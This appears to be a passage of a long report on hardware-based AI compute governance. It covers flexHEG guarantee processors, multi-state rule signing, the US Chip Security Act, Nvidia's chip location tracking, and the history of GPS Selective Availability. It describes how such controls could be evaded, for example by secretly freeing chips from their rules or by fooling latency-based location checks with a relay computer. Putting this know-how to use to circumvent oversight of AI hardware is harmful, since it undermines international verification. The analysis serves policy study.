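The choice of signer would be hard to change later. In Petrie's embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so no update can replace it if someone steals the private key or the signing state leaves the treaty. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. If several states split the private key from the start, they could also pass it on to new holders, as drand's operators can.

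## Chip rules that several states must sign, and rules that can only loosen

Petrie's licenses limit how much a chip computes, but the chip can't distinguish training a model from running one. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would add that ability with a second processor that monitors the AI chip and can block work that breaks agreed rules. Several states would have to sign any change to those rules, so no incumbent could tighten them alone. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned three reports on the idea, published in April 2025.

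### A processor that checks the work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that would handle all data entering or leaving the chip. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. States could use it only for such proofs and punish violations by other means, or they could also load rules into its firmware so that it blocks any computation that breaks them.

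To enforce a training cap, the processors must add up the work of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that every message between chips carry a log of how many operations each chip has contributed. The receiving processor merges this log with its own and keeps the highest number for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A counts 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and gets the correct total of 3,000.

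A developer who reached the cap could save the half-trained model and load it again as if it were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back large amounts of outside data for about three months unless an auditor has vouched for the data. Training a model to ten times the cap would require nine waits, or more than two years, which a patient state could still fit within a five-year bargain.

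Like embedded licensing, built-in guarantee processors would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate about four to eight years. Technicians could add parts to existing chips sooner, but attackers might be able to detach those parts more easily.

### Dalrymple's plan for rules without inspectors

The idea came from David Dalrymple of ARIA. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, set the aim that no state should be technically able to break the rules alone. Chips would check compliance themselves, so nobody would need chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. Periodic broadcasts would deliver new rules that several states had agreed on.

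In Dalrymple's vision, the rules would also limit all later rules, so that no update could, for example, make a chip report to the authorities. An escrow could use the same feature to forbid updates that lower the recipient's allowance or postpone the opening date.

By 2025 Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that early versions probably couldn't work this way. A guarantee processor has access only to computation, and a search for software flaws can involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. No one can yet define a safe model precisely enough for the processor to identify one while the chip's owner tries to defeat the check. Some information would therefore have to reach human judges.

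Dalrymple's plan would also need inspectors after all. It relied on flawless software, a flawless update process and an enclosure that could withstand a state's engineers, and nobody could justifiably trust a new technology that far. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, so the plan would need a registry too. Petrie and colleagues add that states might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

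To limit future rules, engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch," and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update. Any mistake in that layer would be permanent. Even if the engineers succeeded, the states that write the rules might not want to limit their own future choices.

An update could get around a ban on postponing an opening date by leaving the date alone but making the chips so slow, or so dependent on some new permission, that the opening would be worth little. So the ban may be harder to define than it sounds, even if it is easier to define than a ban on backdoors.

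### Who can block a change, and who can stop the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a simpler arrangement in which a few major states or blocs, called approvers, sign each set of rules. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them.
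2. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months.
3. If the owner has not installed a new update by then, the chip locks or falls back to a restrictive baseline.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the current ones.

With five approvers, the signatures would give them these powers:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
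| Change the rules | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules, if a majority must sign | 3 | 3 |
| Extend the current rules, if one signature is enough | 1 | 5 |

Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it. It also lets the government that wants the loosest rules limit how strict they can become, since it can veto anything it finds unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, but a recipient in such a bloc would have no veto of its own.

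A recipient that was an approver could stop the incumbents from lowering its cap. But if lifting the cap in year five required a new rule, one incumbent could block it by refusing to sign, while a majority kept extending the old rule. The recipient's chips would keep running, unlike chips with a lapsed license, but would stay under the cap.

The approvers could avoid a vote in year five by writing the whole schedule into the first set of rules. The guarantee processor has a clock, so a rule could cap training at 10²⁴ operations until a certain date and lift the cap afterwards. Renewing the rules would keep the schedule in place, and the recipient could veto any attempt to remove it. The flexHEG reports do not propose this. If the rules lasted three months at a time, they would still need about twenty renewals in five years, and three of the five approvers could stop the chips by refusing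 a single renewal.

Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimity with voting. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Their formula gives three, but three votes against would still leave the seven needed to pass it. The other states could outvote a state with fewer than four votes and slow down the type of chip it relied on, or force it to share its technology. A recipient might welcome the power to force sharing.

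Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change who signs later updates and how many signatures those updates need. If seven of ten votes were enough to pass an update, the holders of those seven could take away the other three. A unanimity rule would prevent this, because no state could lose its vote without signing the update that removed it.

Updates expire because owners could otherwise keep using old, looser rules. But if the approvers had no way to extend the current rules, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned that an approver could secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign, which would stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

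If a majority of approvers can grant an extension, no single approver can block it to demand concessions, but a group still can. With three approvers, any two could do this to the third, though their own chips would also lock unless they had found a way around the rules.

If one signature were enough for an extension, hostage-taking would be much harder but cheating would be easier. Suppose all five approvers signed stricter rules after an alarming safety test. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in a few of its data centers. Those chips would have no way to detect that stricter rules existed.

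Chips could prove to outsiders which version they were running, but a government could claim that the chips it was using to cheat had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

### What an expired chip may still do

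A chip whose rules have expired could fall back to a permanent baseline instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues' baseline would allow any computation on a small cluster with little outside bandwidth, along with specific larger jobs that authorities had approved, such as running a particular model. They compare it to a bill of rights, because the authorities could not later revoke these uses.

Approved jobs could be valuable to a recipient. If an incumbent encrypted a model for the recipient's chips, the recipient could use it in private but couldn't alter it or copy out the weights. Aarne and Petrie think the incumbent could be unable to withdraw the model. If the baseline listed that model, the recipient could keep running it even after the treaty broke down, but only until the chips wore out.

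The baseline has to be right from the start. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation, and an approved model might turn out to have dangerous uses. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because a generous one would take away much of the rules' force and a meager one would be hardly better than a lock. Petrie and Aarne expect major states to reject any baseline that would keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

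Aarne and Petrie also mention a rule closer to escrow, in which chips would block deployment of a newly trained model until certain other parties had received it. This would keep deposits from becoming outdated, because the recipients would get each new model as it appeared. But they think the rule would be difficult to implement without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider, and that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

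### Rules that can only loosen

Here, a ratchet is a rule under which later rules may only be more permissive than earlier ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues first used the word in the opposite sense in their 2024 flexHEG paper, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which warned that compulsory updates could become a ratchet toward ever more intrusive rules and suggested a permanent baseline as a remedy. Aarne and Petrie reversed the meaning in 2025.

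The easiest way to build a ratchet, where rules can only loosen, is to make updates optional. If the current rules never expire, owners can refuse any update that restricts them further and install only those that benefit them. The chip doesn't need to check whether one set of rules is looser than another.

This protects a recipient from later tightening. If an incumbent state changed government in year three, the new government could not require the recipient's chips to report their location or to obtain a license they hadn't needed before. But owners have to accept or reject each update as a whole, so the approvers could combine a higher training cap with a duty to report every training run.

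A strict ratchet would make the chip itself reject any update that forbids something the current rules allow. If A is the set of computations allowed now and B is the set allowed after the update, the chip would accept the update only if

A ⊆ B

which means that everything in A is also in B. The chip can easily check this for a single number, since the new cap must be at least as high as the old one. But rules can also be whole programs, and no general method can compare every possible pair of programs in this way. A treaty could apply the ratchet only to the training cap, but the approvers could then use the rest of the firmware to hamper the chips.

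Either kind of ratchet forbids tightening the rules but doesn't guarantee that they will ever loosen. A cap could stay at 10²⁴ operations forever, because someone still has to sign each increase, and under unanimity one incumbent can refuse indefinitely. The ratchet may make refusal more likely. If the approvers could lower the cap again, a cautious government might agree to try a higher one for three months. With a ratchet the increase would be permanent, which would give that government a good reason to wait for more evidence.

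Rules that can only loosen also prevent forced security fixes. If a flaw lets owners train models above the cap, fixing it would remove something their chips could do, so they can decline the fix. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this disadvantage and note that the approvers couldn't add new restrictions if evidence of a new danger emerged.

A cap on operations also becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. After five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ when the rules were signed, and if the rules could only loosen, the approvers couldn't lower the cap to compensate.

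Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might be justified after a major AI incident that convinced governments of the danger but left its extent unclear. New chips would initially block all large computations except those on a short list, and updates would add to the list as researchers learned what was safe. The first of these chips might go to data centers that only run approved models.

The approvers would still have some influence over owners who declined updates. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues suggested that up-to-date chips could be set not to work with outdated ones or send them frontier models, though they were unsure whether this would be enough incentive to update. An owner could then keep its old rules but might lose access to new models.

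### A limit that ends on its own

Another flexHEG feature could guarantee that a restriction ends. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period. The owners can't revoke the rule early, and others can verify that it is in force. The rule lapses at the end of the period without anyone's signature.

In the five-year bargain, the recipient could commit its new chips to the training cap for five years. The incumbents would check the commitment before handing over the chips, and would not need to sign anything in year five. Petrie and colleagues did not design the feature for escrow. They treat a lapse as a risk and suggest renewing commitments well before they expire, so that a failure to renew gives the other parties some warning.

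The recipient would want the commitment to lapse, but it would have to trust the chip's clock. It would also need to ensure that no other rule could stop the chips, so they could not use firmware that expires every three months. The incumbents could not extend the cap if they discovered a new danger in year four.

### When cheating would pay

A government that could get around the chips might still prefer to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when it would. Two powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If either breaks it, they race to develop AI. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. P(doom) is the probability of such a catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first power to defect wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Neither power gains by cheating as long as

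U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 probability of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cooperation holds if a power's probability of winning after it defects, P(W|D), is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one.

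Aarne and Petrie base the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. Their value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. The limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56 if U(W) is 2 and to 0.22 if U(W) is 5. In the second case, a power with a one-in-four chance of winning would cheat.

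One of the paper's formulas is wrong. Aarne and Petrie write that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), cooperation is stable however good the defector's chances are. The best possible chance is a P(W|D) of 1, which reduces the inequality to U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. The correct threshold is therefore

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the paper's is 67 percent, so the paper's formula is too strict. If U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent and the paper's is 25 percent, so the formula would count some unstable agreements as stable. For example, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, cheating would be worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than the agreement is worth. The error doesn't affect the limit of 0.74, which follows from the original inequality.

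Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than it is in the model. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The model also has no opening date, so it leaves out how an escrow would change the agreement's value over time. If the incumbents valued the agreement at 0.8 once they had to give the recipient access, their limit would fall to 0.8 ÷ 1.35, or 0.59. They would then be more tempted to cheat as the opening approached.

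### Proof without enforcement

Aarne and Petrie think agreements that rely on verification may be more stable than enforced rules. If one side stops proving compliance or is caught cheating, the other can abandon the limits immediately. Cheating first then brings little advantage, and P(W|D) stays close to 0.5. With their other numbers, cheating is worth about 0.68, well below the value of the agreement.

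Under enforced rules, a state that secretly bypassed the restrictions on its chips could gain a longer lead, because its rivals would need time to free their own. If this raised its chance of winning to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08. A software flaw could free many chips at once. If the cheater were also an approver, it could veto any update that would release its rivals.

Verification also has a weakness. It leaves all the chips physically able to do what the agreement forbids, so both sides could start a dangerous race at once if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie note that enforced rules would be more stable than verification if a short burst of cheating could bring decisive victory. They did not find such a victory plausible in April 2025, because near-real-time verification might leave the cheater only hours.

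A verification agreement would suit the recipient in the five-year bargain. The recipient would receive fully usable chips at the start and prove regularly for five years that it was keeping its training below the cap. No incumbent would have to sign or unlock anything in year five. But if the recipient stopped proving compliance in year two, the incumbents could only retaliate, for example by abandoning their own limits or refusing to deliver more chips.

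## Tracking and licensing Nvidia chips in US law, and China's response

Inspectors who want proof of what a chip has done first have to find the chip. The US government also wants to find chips so it can keep the best ones out of China. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, so American rules for its exports affect almost every state that might join an AI treaty. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia had begun to demand them from some customers. A member of Congress had also announced a bill under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

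### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga and seven cosponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on advanced AI chips before companies export them. A company with an export license would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

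Cotton's text also ordered Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce could then require any mechanism it considered appropriate, including for any national security or foreign policy objective.

Later drafts gave Commerce more time and more choice than Cotton's bill did. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal experience, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026.

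| Latest date after the Act becomes law | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year |
| Reporting rule | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Further mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | 2 years after the study, mandatory | 2 years after the study, optional |

If the March text became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the further ones might not arrive until December 2030. By then, a five-year bargain signed when the law took effect would have only a year left.

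The newer drafts also let Commerce choose methods other than electronic tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips abroad, and "ping-based" verification, in which a chip answers messages from a trusted server. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating items off-site before a periodic audit. American prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 indictment that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

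*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Cotton's original text had no such clause.

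The Action Fund claims that the Act forbids kill switches, but the words it quotes mean only that the Act doesn't require them. Nvidia could still install one, and Congress could still require one in another law.

### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), which gives no vote count. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both could be right, since a committee can take a voice vote first and a recorded vote later the same day.

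Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. An amendment dated 28 June on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) kept the one-year deadline for the first mechanisms. By November the Senate's defense bill included the Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

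On 4 December the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to include all three measures in the final defense bill. This made the Chip Security Act likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released or passed the bill.

### How Nvidia estimates where a chip is

Nvidia already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips' temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program is read-only and can't change how a server is set up, and has published the source code so that customers can check what it collects.

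The tool can also help to locate a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that Nvidia developed a way to estimate location from data about the chip and from network delays. Nvidia has not published the details, but the principle is simple. A signal in a glass fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time between a server's message and the chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be:

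maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

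The method works less well near borders, because a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China may have almost the same delay. A smuggler could also defeat the method by leaving a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in place of the missing chip. Preventing this would require each reply to carry a signature that only the real chip can produce.

Fleet Intelligence can check such signatures on Nvidia's two newest generations of AI chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It is unclear whether the location estimate uses these signatures. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during government audits.

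### From a free tool to a condition of sale

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI computing to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These providers would use it to show Commerce auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

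At the time, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data center processors. That is a modest number for a global system, since Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra alone probably took more than 100,000 chips. The figure also doesn't measure how well the tool detects smuggling, because enrollment was voluntary and smugglers are unlikely to have enrolled.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The most obvious penalty would be to stop selling them chips. Nvidia has said its processors contain no remote off-switch, so chips already installed should keep running if a customer removed the program. A recipient could tolerate a sales cutoff more easily than an expiring license, at least until it needed replacement chips.

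### Foster's license to operate

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors. The act would help officials find a smuggled chip but would not let them disable it. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce another bill the following year. According to Infobae, advanced processors would need a license to operate under his plan and would have to verify it before connecting.

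Before the Chip Security Act was introduced in 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He then cosponsored the Act, which required tracking but only a study of stronger controls. His new bill may have better prospects because his party is due to take control of the House in January 2027, but it would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

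The published descriptions don't specify who would issue the licenses, how long they would last, or what would happen if the issuer didn't respond. An escrow would depend almost entirely on these details. If Commerce issued short licenses, for example, it could stop a recipient's chips by not renewing their licenses, as with the embedded off-switch described earlier. If each chip needed only one permanent license at delivery, Commerce could prevent it from starting but couldn't stop it afterwards.

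Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply with the Chip Security Act's tracking rules. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia's decision in November to impose tracking on its own customers weakens that objection, at least for rough location checks. A license that controls whether a chip starts would require a much bigger change to the hardware or firmware, and Foster did not mention it in his account of the private talks.

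### Smuggling and security flaws

Supporters of the Act mostly cite smuggling. American prosecutors allege that one scheme diverted about $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Paper records are of little use once someone has repacked the machines in unmarked boxes and sent them through a third country, but a chip that has to respond to a server might reveal that it has moved.

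They also argue that tracking could lead to freer trade. According to the Senate bill, it may allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more of America's partners. This is plausible, because if Washington can tell whether chips stay in Malaysia, it has less reason to limit sales there for fear that the chips will end up in China. A country that wants American chips and has no plans to resell them might gladly accept the tracking.

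Nvidia mainly objects to hidden controls. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) quotes a company statement that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor." A hacker or hostile state could gain control of any means of disabling chips remotely, and foreign customers might stop trusting American hardware. These are good arguments against a kill switch, but they are weaker against a read-only program whose code customers can inspect, which may be why Nvidia was willing to make that program compulsory.

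Some critics expected location tracking to lead to more intrusive controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the study in the original bill could result in mechanisms that slow chips down or shut them off. The later clause on kill switches addresses part of this concern. Foster's plan for a second bill suggests that the critics were right about some supporters' aims.

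### China and the H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and had only just agreed to let them resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Vietnam Star also reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities." Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches.

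Cotton's bill was still in committee at that point, but the proposal alone was enough to make a chip already on sale look suspect in Beijing. Nvidia had no easy way to dispel the suspicion. It could publish designs and invite experts to examine samples, but a state that feared a hidden switch would also have to believe that the samples matched the chips it had bought. Pakistan's government faced the same difficulty with American nuclear controls.

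The attestation in Fleet Intelligence does little to show whether Nvidia has put an off-switch in a chip's firmware. Nvidia's service compares what each chip reports about its firmware with the values Nvidia expects. A pass shows Nvidia and the owner that nobody has altered the firmware since Nvidia made it, but firmware that Nvidia had made with an off-switch would also pass.

Distrust has not ended Chinese demand. Eastland reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, and smugglers also find buyers for more advanced ones. A company that buys smuggled chips can accept some risk if it expects to recover the cost within a year or two. But a government that had given up training its own frontier models in return for foreign chips would have much more to lose if the chips stopped working.

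### What the recipient would still lack

The Chip Security Act would give a country no right to more chips, even if the country accepted tracking and proved for five years that every chip had stayed in place. The Act comes closest to promising access in a passage of Cotton's bill that mentions freer exports, but that passage only states the opinion of Congress and creates no duties. The bill also calls for yearly reports from Commerce, including any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips with approved mechanisms, but nobody has to follow the recommendations.

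The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two accompanying measures, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A recipient would instead need a restriction that lasts *at most* a fixed period, such as 18 months or five years, and then ends even if the US government wants to extend it. Congress could write such a limit into law, but a later Congress could repeal it before the restriction was due to end.

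Placing the recipient's chips in a neutral country would not avoid American control either. New Commerce rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and Eastland describes them as a first step toward keeping Chinese companies off any cluster in the world that could train advanced models. The third measure, the Match Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and require companies to get US permission to service restricted machines already there. This would make it harder for a recipient that lost access to American chips to make its own.

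Commerce alone would write the tracking rules under the Chip Security Act, whereas under the flexHEG proposal several states would have to sign any change. An escrow could still reuse some of the technology. Rehman suggests that the record of exported chips that Commerce may choose to keep could later help to verify a treaty, and incumbents would want such a record before they delivered 100,000 chips to a recipient. But the Act applies only to chips that leave the United States, so the record would omit those that stayed in American data centers. If the incumbents had also promised to limit their own training, the recipient could not use the record to check on them.

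## Built-in limits that were later lifted: GPS, Nvidia graphics cards and Intel processors

Nobody has yet built Petrie's off-switch, a flexHEG processor or the license Foster wants, so nobody knows how their operators would behave when a limit was due to end. Some older limits have already reached that point. The US government deliberately made civilian Global Positioning System (GPS) signals less accurate until 2000, when President Clinton ended the policy six years early. In 2021 Nvidia limited the speed of cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, then lifted the limit by mistake. It restored the limit on newer cards, but a mining company later bypassed it. Also in 2021, Intel announced a plan to sell server processors with features that stayed off until the buyer paid for them. Intel seems to have quietly dropped the program since, and it is unclear what will happen to the features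 that nobody unlocked.

### Errors added to the GPS signal

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time signals of several satellites. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites added errors to the public signals. The US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* explains that the satellites varied their clock signals and altered the orbital data they broadcast. The errors followed a code, so authorized receivers could remove them. A civilian receiver could be off by about 100 meters, and the errors changed in a way that kept users from quickly averaging them out.

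The policy took effect on 25 March 1990. The government set the errors to zero that September to support Operation Desert Storm, the war against Iraq, and restored them on 1 July 1991. Civilian users therefore gained the better signal and lost it again five years before anyone promised to end the limit.

Users could also get around the limit. A station that knows its exact position can measure the error in the GPS signals and broadcast a correction, which lets nearby receivers determine their position to within 1 to 7 meters. The US Coast Guard ran such stations, correcting errors that another part of the government was adding. A National Research Council committee noted in *The Global Positioning System* (1995) that an enemy could do significant damage even with 100-meter accuracy. The committee favored jamming the civilian signal where necessary, which would also deprive the enemy of the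 corrections.

### A promise that the government would judge for itself

The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced the government's intention to stop using Selective Availability within a decade. The military would first get enough time and resources to prepare, and the Defense Department would develop other ways to prevent hostile use of GPS. From 2000 on, the president would decide every year whether to keep using Selective Availability.

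This arrangement was much weaker than an escrow with an opening date, because the errors would not stop automatically in 2006 and the policy named no penalty if they continued. The government would also judge for itself whether its military was ready. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said he had "committed the U.S." to ending the practice by 2006, a stronger promise than the one in the original policy.

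The decision took well over a year to prepare. In December 1998, according to the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Assistant Secretary of Defense Arthur Money asked the military's joint staff for a plan. The armed services and intelligence agencies studied the question for 14 months, and the joint staff recommended the change on 17 February 2000. Clinton approved it on 28 April and announced it on 1 May.

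Money told reporters that the government had always intended to end the practice, but not before it had another way to deny GPS to an enemy. The final test of that ability took place shortly before the joint staff reported. If the test had failed, Clinton could have kept the errors without breaking any promise, because 2006 was still six years away. Reporters wondered whether an international radio conference the following week or the end of Clinton's term explained the timing. Money denied that the conference was the motive and said that the lack of this ability had been the only obstacle. Outsiders could not check this because he refused to describe the new method.

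Outsiders could easily check the result. Money had announced the change for midnight Greenwich Mean Time, but it came about four hours later, shortly after midnight in Washington. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* includes measurements from stations in Antarctica, Kenya, Russia and China, which all recorded the errors disappearing within a minute or two.

| Measurement | With the added errors | Without them |
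|---|---|---|
| Official figures for ordinary civilian receivers | about 100 m | 10–20 m |
| Station in Erlanger, Kentucky (95 percent of readings) | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |

The Kentucky readings are from 1 and 3 May 2000. The station used two GPS frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, which basic receivers of the time could not do, so its readings were more accurate than most users could expect.

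### Local jamming and satellites without the switch

The US government ended its worldwide limit on GPS only after it could limit the signal locally. According to *Selective Availability* on the official GPS website, the old errors could not be confined to one region. With the new method, Money said, the United States could deny GPS somewhere like the Balkans without affecting people in Berlin or Athens. That decision would go up the military chain of command to the White House. The State Department had told allies about the plan informally, which Money described as more of a notification than a consultation.

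The government could also have brought back the worldwide errors, since switching them off was, in Money's words, "essentially a software fix." It had a strong reason to consider this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but six days later the board that managed GPS announced that it still had no intention of using Selective Availability again. This is good evidence of restraint, although the promise was easier to keep once the military could jam GPS locally. In the same notice, the board reminded users that GPS remained under the control of the national command. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, the board confirmed that the military could deny GPS within a war zone without disrupting it elsewhere.

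The White House's *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* (2004) replaced the 1996 directive after eight years, before the decade mentioned in the directive's promise was over. The errors had already stopped by then, but if they had not, recipients would have had to hope that the new administration would carry the promise over.

In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to add errors. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would remove "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) acknowledged that the change would not materially improve performance, and presented it as a sign of commitment. This was a stronger commitment than the 2000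 announcement, because a later president could reverse a policy in a day but could not turn on a feature the satellites lacked.

The new satellites arrived slowly. The first GPS III satellite went into orbit in 2018. *Space Segment* counted only six among the 31 operational satellites in July 2023, and the tenth and last was launched on 21 April 2026. The U.S. Space Force (2026) then put the active constellation at 32, so at least 22 satellites still had older designs. Official descriptions list the absence of Selective Availability only for GPS III, which suggests that some or all of the older satellites may still be able to add errors. In 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS Constellation Status* still listed satellites from a group launched between 1997 and 2004 with a design life of seven and a half years.

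A promise to leave the off-switch out of the next generation of AI chips would have the same problem for a recipient. The chips it received at the signing would still have the switch, and the newer ones would help only if the incumbents delivered them. Designers would need something like a permanent unlock to remove the switch from installed chips, and Petrie's papers don't include one.

Removing one switch also leaves the others. The United States still operates every GPS satellite and can still jam the signals.

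### Nvidia's limit on mining

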